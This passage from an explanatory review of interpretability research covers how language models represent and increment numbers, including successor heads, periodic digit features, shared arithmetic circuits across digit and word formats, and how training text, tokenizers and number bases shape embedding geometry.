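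Seventeen of the 28 neurons meet the researchers' criterion for separating the two inputs in this way on the hours task. All 28 mix the inputs on ordinary sums, so this account of the multiplication is clearer for the hours task.

Feucht and colleagues studied one model and caution that others may work differently. They covered only three kinds of cycle and only questions that add an offset, leaving out questions such as "four months before July" or the number of months from July to September. They also did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February.

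### The same sum in digits and words

Many models are much worse at "forty-four plus twenty-two" than at "44 + 22", even though a mechanism that works for months as well as numbers might seem likely to work for any wording of a sum. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 2,000 additions and subtractions in 13 models from six families, including Qwen-3, Gemma-2, Llama-3 and OLMo-3.

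They located the circuit for each format with attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching that estimates the effect of every MLP neuron at once. The circuit consisted of the 1% of neurons with the highest scores. For each model, they divided the number of neurons found in both the digit circuit and the circuit for a language by the number found in at least one of them:

| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with the digit circuit | Approximate share of each circuit in common |
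|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

The last column follows from the overlap because the circuits are the same size. Two random selections would share about 1% of their neurons, so the models reuse part of the digit circuit for words, but roughly three-quarters of the English circuit is different from the digit circuit.

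Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 for English and 0.58 for Spanish. The correlation for Italian, 0.47, was not statistically significant. Most models were also more likely to answer a problem written in words correctly when they relied more on the digit circuit. When a model hardly used that circuit, its answer was almost always wrong, but using it did not guarantee a correct one.

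De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that overlap between circuits does not reveal what the neurons compute, but their results are still a reason not to assume that a model always uses the same circuit for equivalent questions. Feucht and colleagues also found that wording affects accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B answered 81% of month questions correctly with the researchers' usual wording, but only 19% when asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth.

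### Counting up as a turn

Counting up is adding one, and both operations could use the same number representation. The mod-10 features that Gould and colleagues found in successor heads' inputs and Fourier features can be two mathematical descriptions of the same representation, although each mod-10 feature stands for a single remainder rather than an angle.

The waves that make up any ten-step pattern, with periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, need nine coordinates: a cosine and a sine for each of the first four, and only one for period 2. The constant makes ten, the same as the number of mod-10 features f₀ to f₉. For k from 0 to 5, define

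c_k = Σ f_r cos(2πkr/10) and s_k = Σ f_r sin(2πkr/10), summed over r = 0, …, 9.

The mod-10 features can then be written in terms of these waves:

f_r = (1/10) · [c₀ + 2 Σ (c_k cos(2πkr/10) + s_k sin(2πkr/10)) + (−1)^r c₅],

where the sum covers k = 1 to 4. Since each set can produce the other, the two sets of vectors span exactly the same space. A helix with only periods 2, 5 and 10 would cover just part of it, because it leaves out 10/3 and 5/2.

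Increasing r by one turns the angle for each wave by 36° × k:

| Period | Turn for adding one | Example: from 7 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36° | 252° to 288° |
| 5 | 72° | 144° to 216° |
| 10/3 | 108° | 36° to 144° |
| 5/2 | 144° | 288° to 72° |
| 2 | 180° | 180° to 0° |

The same turns take 9 to 0. All this is mathematics, not a finding about trained heads.

It does suggest why an attention head could count up without help from an MLP block. A model needs the multiplication step only when both numbers vary. If one of them is always 1, its cosine and sine are constants, and at period 10 the equations for adding angles become

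cos(A + 36°) = 0.81 cos A − 0.59 sin A

sin(A + 36°) = 0.81 sin A + 0.59 cos A.

Counting up by 1 is a fixed turn of the circles, which an attention head's OV matrix can make because it is a fixed matrix. The same matrix could not add 1 in one prompt and 6 in another. So even if counting and general addition use the same circles, different parts of the model may carry them out. An attention head may make the fixed turn, while MLP neurons combine two variable numbers.

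### Does a successor head make these turns?

In one experiment that fits this idea, Gould and colleagues passed each mod-10 feature through the successor head without the rest of the token's vector. The head raised the scores of numbers whose last digit was one higher, so f₇ raised the scores of numbers ending in 8. To the extent that the head does this evenly for all ten features, it is making the turns in the table.

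A list of ten separate associations, from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on, would produce the same result. Measuring each period separately would be more informative, but Gould and colleagues did not do this. Such a test would also have to account for the head reading one kind of vector and writing another. In Pythia-1.4B, the output of the first MLP block does not directly promote the token it represents, so they trained a linear map from these vectors to ones that do. The map recovered the right token for 97.4% of 1,000 held-out tokens.

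That map could serve as a baseline with no rotation. If the head rotates the number's circular components, its output should be 36° ahead of the mapped vector at period 10, 72° ahead at period 5 and 180° ahead at period 2. The strength of each period would also matter, because a head that passed on only some of them would be using a simpler code than ten separate remainders.

Weekdays are the clearest evidence against a single mechanism. Successor heads increment weekdays, but editing the mod-10 features does not steer them on this task. Gould and colleagues also trained probes on numerals to predict the remainder for every divisor from 2 to 25, then tested them on words. The mod-10 probe did best overall but got only four of the seven days right. The mod-7 probe, which would suit a weekly cycle, got none right. For months, the mod-10 probe got ten of the twelve right, while the mod-12 probe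 got eight.

This seems to conflict with the weekday results in Llama-3.1-8B, where neurons with periods of 2, 5 and 10 help to find the day. The results may differ because they come from different stages of the models' computation. Gould and colleagues studied vectors from the first MLP block, while the Llama neurons are in layer 18 and act after attention has gathered the day and the offset. Feucht and colleagues found only a noisy match between days and numbers in Llama's embeddings. A model may therefore have no usable number for "Monday" at first and compute one only when a question requires it. A head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" would not need that number.

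*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that a language model may be able to do one task by several partly overlapping routes. A model could use a successor head to name the next day in a list, but the addition neurons to work out "five days after Monday". The routes might still overlap, since Lan and colleagues' ablations in Llama-2-7B, which included the successor head, also harmed answers about later months.

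The question "what is one day after Monday?" has features of both tasks. Feucht and colleagues included offsets of one, but these made up only 12 of their 288 month questions and 7 of their 98 weekday questions, and they did not analyse them separately. The model could use a different mechanism for all of these questions with little effect on the averages. Setting the 28 neurons to zero while Llama-3.1-8B continues "Monday, Tuesday," would test whether the model needs those neurons to count up. The reverse test would be to remove its highest-scoring successor heads and compare how much this harms its answers to "one day after" and "five days after" questions.

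## Why do separately trained models arrive at the same number features?

Separately trained models arrive at the same number features largely because they learn from text in which numbers follow decimal patterns. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch, changing one factor at a time, and found that other factors matter too. In models trained on ordinary text, spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared under every condition, but a linear probe could recover remainders well only with suitable text, architecture and optimizer. In models trained only on sums, both the spikes and the remainders depended on the tokenizer and the number base.

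### Round numbers and Fourier spikes

Number frequencies follow a pattern that repeats every ten because people favour round numbers. A speaker may say that 200 people attended a meeting when the exact count was 197 or 204. Woodin and Lorson counted every number in two large collections of English and found that round numbers were unusually common, particularly among larger values. The same is true in Dutch, French and German. A number's size also affects how often it occurs. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) lists size among the four main influences.

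If every multiple of ten occurs more often than its neighbours by the same amount, the extra occurrences form evenly spaced peaks. The Fourier transform of these peaks is equally strong at all five frequencies from 1/10 to 5/10, including those for periods 10, 5 and 2. If other multiples of five are also common, the transform becomes stronger at 2/10 and 4/10.

To test whether how often each number appears is enough to produce the spikes in the embeddings' spectrum, Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers. This kept 200 more common than 197 but removed any connection between a number and the words or numbers around it. The embeddings kept nearly the same spectrum, while the accuracy of the probes for remainders fell to chance.

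A model trained on this text can still reduce its loss by learning how common each number is. Its vectors therefore need to reflect frequency, which follows a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. But 41 and 42 have similar frequencies because neither is round, so a probe has little information for identifying most last digits.

### What the surrounding text adds

Fu and colleagues made several less drastic changes to the training text and trained the same kind of transformer from scratch for each one. In some runs, they divided the text into segments containing at most one, two or eight number tokens and blocked attention between segments. In others, they cut the text into short, fixed-length windows.

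They also replaced the numbers in each text with a run of consecutive numbers from other documents, leaving every word in place. A list such as 1, 2, 3 could therefore keep its order but end up among unrelated words.

| Training text | κ for n mod 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0% |
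| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| One number per segment | 45.0% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8% |
| Numbers drawn at random by frequency | chance |

When each segment contains only one number, the model cannot learn from numbers appearing together, yet κ is still 45.0%. The words near a number must therefore carry information about its last digit. Fu and colleagues do not identify these words, but ordinal endings are one likely source, because "st" follows 21, 31 and 41, while "nd" follows 22, 32 and 42. A model could learn this pattern even with a context window of two tokens.

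Models also learn about numbers from other numbers, since κ rises to 77.2% when a segment can contain eight of them. It is harder to say which source matters more, because swapping numbers gives a lower κ than isolating them but, unlike isolation, also creates false associations between numbers and words.

The difference affects later learning. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of these models on addition problems with six-digit and nine-digit numbers, and the one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers. The first model's separable remainders may have helped, but the original text also contained other information about numbers that the second model never saw.

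### Architecture and optimizer

Standard attention is not necessary for separable remainders. Besides the Gated DeltaNet, Fu and colleagues trained Mamba-2, which also carries a fixed-size summary of the text forward. Both came close to the transformer, and Mamba-2 overtook it with one of the two optimizers:

| Architecture | κ for n mod 10 with Muon | κ for n mod 10 with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
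| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |

AdamW scales the update to each weight separately, while Muon adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that it has roughly equal strength in every direction. Neither was better for all three architectures. In the Muon runs, Muon trained only the weight matrices in the layers, and AdamW still trained the embeddings. The choice of optimizer must therefore have affected the number vectors indirectly, by changing what the rest of the network learned.

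The LSTM, whose remainders a probe could not recover, did worse than two much simpler methods trained on the same text. Word2vec, which learns a fixed vector for each word from the words near it, reached a κ of 29.3%. PPMI, which records the words that occur together more often than chance, reached 27.1%. Useful information was therefore available without a deep network, but the LSTM failed to put it into its embeddings in a separable form.

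The residual connections that raised the LSTM's κ for last digits to 39% also made its number vectors vary more evenly across directions. Among numbers with the same last digit, the ratio between the most and least variable directions fell from about 8,600 to about 1,000. Residual connections may help because they give the training signal a more direct path back to the embeddings, but Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

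### Sums that wrap around

A model can also acquire these features from arithmetic alone. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on only additions, using two random seeds with each optimizer. When the numbers had up to nine digits, and so took up to three tokens each, every run produced sharp spikes, and probes recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 nearly perfectly.

The reason they give is that adding in groups of three digits creates remainder problems. In 456,789 + 123,456 = 580,245, the last groups add up to 789 + 456 = 1,245, so the model has to output 245 and carry 1. In general, if aᵢ and bᵢ are the tokens at one position and γᵢ is the carry, the output token is

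cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1,000.

Representing only a number's size doesn't work well for addition modulo 1,000, where 789 + 456 gives 245, which is smaller than either number. The last digit is more useful, since 9 + 6 ends in 5 whether or not the sum wraps around. The same is true of any period that divides 1,000, because subtracting 1,000 doesn't change a number's remainder after division by that period, as it would with a period of 7. These models also use the same vectors for input numbers and for scoring answers, so the task directly affects the embeddings.

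When every number in a sum is a single token, the sums do not wrap around. For sums of up to 999, the training examples would be the same whether the model added modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111, and it could also learn to add by size. In this setting, the spectra varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance for every divisor. With AdamW, the model trained with one seed suddenly learned to solve unseen sums, while the model trained with the other never did.

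There are only about 500,000 such sums, far fewer than with nine-digit numbers, so the smaller variety could also explain the difference. Another experiment therefore compared two tokenizers on six-digit addition. The model learned the spikes and remainders when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. This is better evidence for the tokenizer's role, although the second tokenizer also has far more number tokens, and the model sees each one less often.

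The explanation also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 XL developed no spikes when trained from scratch on addition, because every number in their problems was a single token. But models trained on text can acquire these features without addition problems. A probe could still recover many remainders from the model trained with only one number per segment, which never had two numbers to add.

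### Why base 16 fails

If the periods come from decimal notation, another number base should produce different ones. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in three bases:

| Base | Factors with no common divisor | Remainders a probe recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 5 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3 × 5 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none | none |

The result for base 15 shows that periods 2 and 10 are not built into transformers. Fu and colleagues explain the failure in base 16 with the Chinese remainder theorem. When two factors share no divisor other than 1, a remainder after division by their product is equivalent to a pair of independent remainders, one for each factor. For example, the last digit of 7 + 8 must be odd, because one number is odd and the other even. It must also be divisible by 5, because 7 and 8 leave remainders of 2 and 3 when divided by 5, and these add up to 5.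 The only digit that meets both conditions is 5. Base 16 can't be split this way because 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so any two factors whose product is 16 share the divisor 2, unless one of them is 1.

A model trained on multiplication represented digits with a geometry that matches the decimal split into 2 and 5. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with implicit chain of thought, which starts training with written intermediate steps and gradually removes them. With implicit chain of thought, the ten digits formed a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. One direction encoded the remainder after division by 2, and the position around a pentagon encoded the remainder after division by 5. Ordinary fine-tuning produced no obvious pattern, so the geometry depends on the training method as well as the task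 and the base.

The Chinese remainder theorem is still not a sufficient explanation, because Fourier features can form without independent subproblems. The small networks that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 learned to represent numbers on circles, even though 113 is prime and the task cannot be split into smaller moduli.

The explanation also fits poorly with the wrap-around explanation. Adding groups of three decimal digits is addition modulo 1,000, which splits into remainders for 8 and 125. The remainders for 2 and 5 are useful because 2 and 5 divide 1,000. But 2 also divides 16, so whether a base-16 sum is odd or even depends only on whether its inputs are odd or even. If any consistent remainder were enough, the base-16 model should have learned the remainder for 2.

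Models can learn remainders for powers of two. In six of the eight pretrained models that Fu and colleagues probed, κ for n mod 4 was between 82% and 99%, compared with 33% for a probe that could only tell odd from even. Those models learned from text, so this finding does not directly contradict the result for addition, but it shows that the remainder is not too hard to represent.

*Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) provides similar evidence. It trained transformers to find the largest number that divides two others. Accuracy was 61.8% in base 11, 84.7% in base 10 and 96.8% in base 420. The models learned the divisors that can be identified from a number's last two digits, including 16, a power of two, in base 420. The base therefore influences which divisors a model learns, but the pattern depends on the final digits rather than on a split into independent factors.

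In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025), models using bases 999 and 1,000 outperformed those using two prime bases. This result cannot separate the effect of small divisors from that of coprime factors, because 999 and 1,000 have both. Base 16 is the only base in Fu and colleagues' comparison that cannot be split into coprime factors, and it is unclear how well that model learned to add. Training models in bases 9, 25 and 27, which have small divisors but cannot be split this way, would be a stronger test.

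### From word statistics to a circle

The controlled runs show that nearby words and numbers matter, but not why they should produce circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive circles from how often words occur together. Their theory applies to simple embedding methods such as word2vec. For words i and j, it starts from

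M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)],

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are their overall frequencies. M_ij is positive when they occur together more often than chance. Training makes the dot product of two word vectors approximately equal to M_ij, provided that the vectors have enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues later relax the condition on the eigenvalues.

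Now suppose that M_ij for two months depends only on the distance between them. January and March then have the same value as November and January. Write this value as C(d), where d is the distance in months, and number the months m = 0 to 11. To find the directions along which the vectors vary, take a wave that completes k cycles per year, cos(30°km), and multiply it by M:

Σ C(|d|) cos(30°k(m + d)) = λ_k cos(30°km), summed over d = −5, …, 6,

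where λ_k = Σ C(|d|) cos(30°kd).

The sum on the left gives back the same wave because the months on either side of m have equal weights. When we expand cos(30°k(m + d)), the sine terms for d and −d therefore cancel. The wave is an eigenvector of M, meaning that multiplication by M changes only its strength, by the factor λ_k. The same calculation works for sin(30°km), with the same λ_k. The two waves place month m at

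√(λ_k/6) · (cos 30°km, sin 30°km),

which is a point on a circle.

As an example, let C be 1 for a month with itself and halve with each month of distance, so that it is ½ for neighbouring months and 1/64 for months half a year apart:

| Cycles per year, k | Angle between neighbouring months | λ_k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 1.98 |
| 2 | 60° | 0.98 |
| 3 | 90° | 0.61 |
| 4 | 120° | 0.42 |
| 5 | 150° | 0.36 |
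| 6 | 180° | 0.33 |

The slowest wave is the strongest, so the months lie in order around a circle along the two main directions. The circle can form without any text describing the year as a cycle, as long as months close together in the calendar tend to occur together and December is as close to January as June is to July.

### Removing the months from each other's company

Karkada and colleagues measured these statistics in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. How often two months appeared together did depend mostly on how far apart they are in the calendar, and fell roughly exponentially with that distance. The resulting word vectors formed the predicted circle, except that "May" was out of place because it is also a verb. The language model Gemma 2 2B had a similar circle, with "May" closer to its proper position when the prompt made clear that it was a month.

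Years form a line with two ends rather than a cycle, so the theory predicts open curves made of waves. The vectors for 1700 to 2020 followed these curves closely, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia articles discuss the wars so often that those years have different statistics from other years.

The circle does not depend on months occurring together. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal and occur more often with some months than with others. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

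Vectors with fewer dimensions than the vocabulary can keep only the strongest patterns in M. A seasonal pattern that involves many words is strong, while the pairs of months account for only 144 entries in M. This may also explain why a model that is given one number at a time can still learn about last digits, since many words could be associated with numbers that share an ending.

For ordinary numbers, though, the theory is incomplete. If co-occurrence falls smoothly as two numbers get further apart, the strength of the waves falls smoothly with frequency, and nothing stands out at period 10. A spike there would require numbers 10, 20 or 30 apart to occur together unusually often. Karkada and colleagues did not measure whether they do, and the symmetry probably holds less well for numbers, because 50 and 60 are both round while 53 and 63 are not. Word2vec, which learns only from pairs of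 nearby words, also falls far short of the transformer's κ of 85.4% on the same text.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. It proves that if a set of changes, such as shifting every month by one, leaves the co-occurrence statistics the same, those changes determine the possible shapes of the embeddings. The text determines which of these shapes are strongest.

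The researchers first repeated the test on months with a smaller sample of Wikipedia. The eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59 for the yearly wave, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the wave with two cycles per year. The symmetry is only approximate, since perfect symmetry would make the two values in each pair equal. Even so, the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels.

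Storan and colleagues then studied the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Shifting every chord by the same interval, or swapping major and minor chords in a mirror image, leaves the statistics roughly unchanged, so the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for each kind of chord. The chord vectors matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and those of a small transformer trained on chords matched a similar prediction at 0.91.

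For stars and constellations, the corresponding symmetry is rotation of the sky, and the predicted patterns are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found them in the expected order in five of seven language models. The match in text was weaker, with a similarity of 0.55 in four astronomy books, against 0.22 for shuffled positions. They chose those four from 24 books because words for nearby objects tended to occur together in them, so the selection favours the theory.

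The chords and stars are good evidence that symmetry in text can shape embeddings in ways unrelated to decimal notation. But the proofs cover word embeddings, and Storan and colleagues acknowledge that extending them to the activations of large language models is based on observation, not proof.

### Does any of this explain successor heads?

None of these theories explains why successor heads form. They are about the positions of word vectors, but a successor head is part of a circuit that turns one vector into another. At most, they explain why a head might receive suitable input. If numbers already lie on circles, a fixed matrix can move each one to the next, but training still has to produce that matrix.

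Models have a reason to learn number features because these help them predict the next item in the numbered lists, dates and lettered points in their training text. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked the circuit that Pythia models use to choose a number greater than a given one. Successor heads in this circuit emerged at about the same time as induction heads, when or just before the models' performance improved, which gives some further support to this explanation. The study summed the scores of all the heads in the circuit, so its measure can show a common period of growth even though Gould and colleagues found no consistent sudden change in the best head's score.

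Similar text and tokenizers do not guarantee a successor head. GPT-2 Large shares both with GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, but its best head scores below the threshold. Number features appear more consistently across models than successor heads do, so whatever produces the features is probably not enough to produce the head.

Models trained on Fu and colleagues' altered texts could help test the connection. With only one number per segment, the training text never shows 4 following 3, but it can still include lists of months, days and letters. If a model trained on it developed a successor head that also turned 3 into 4, the ability to increment would have transferred to numbers from other sequences. If the head incremented only months, days and letters, that would suggest that models need to train on sequences of numbers to learn to count. Nobody appears to have calculated successor scores for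 these models.
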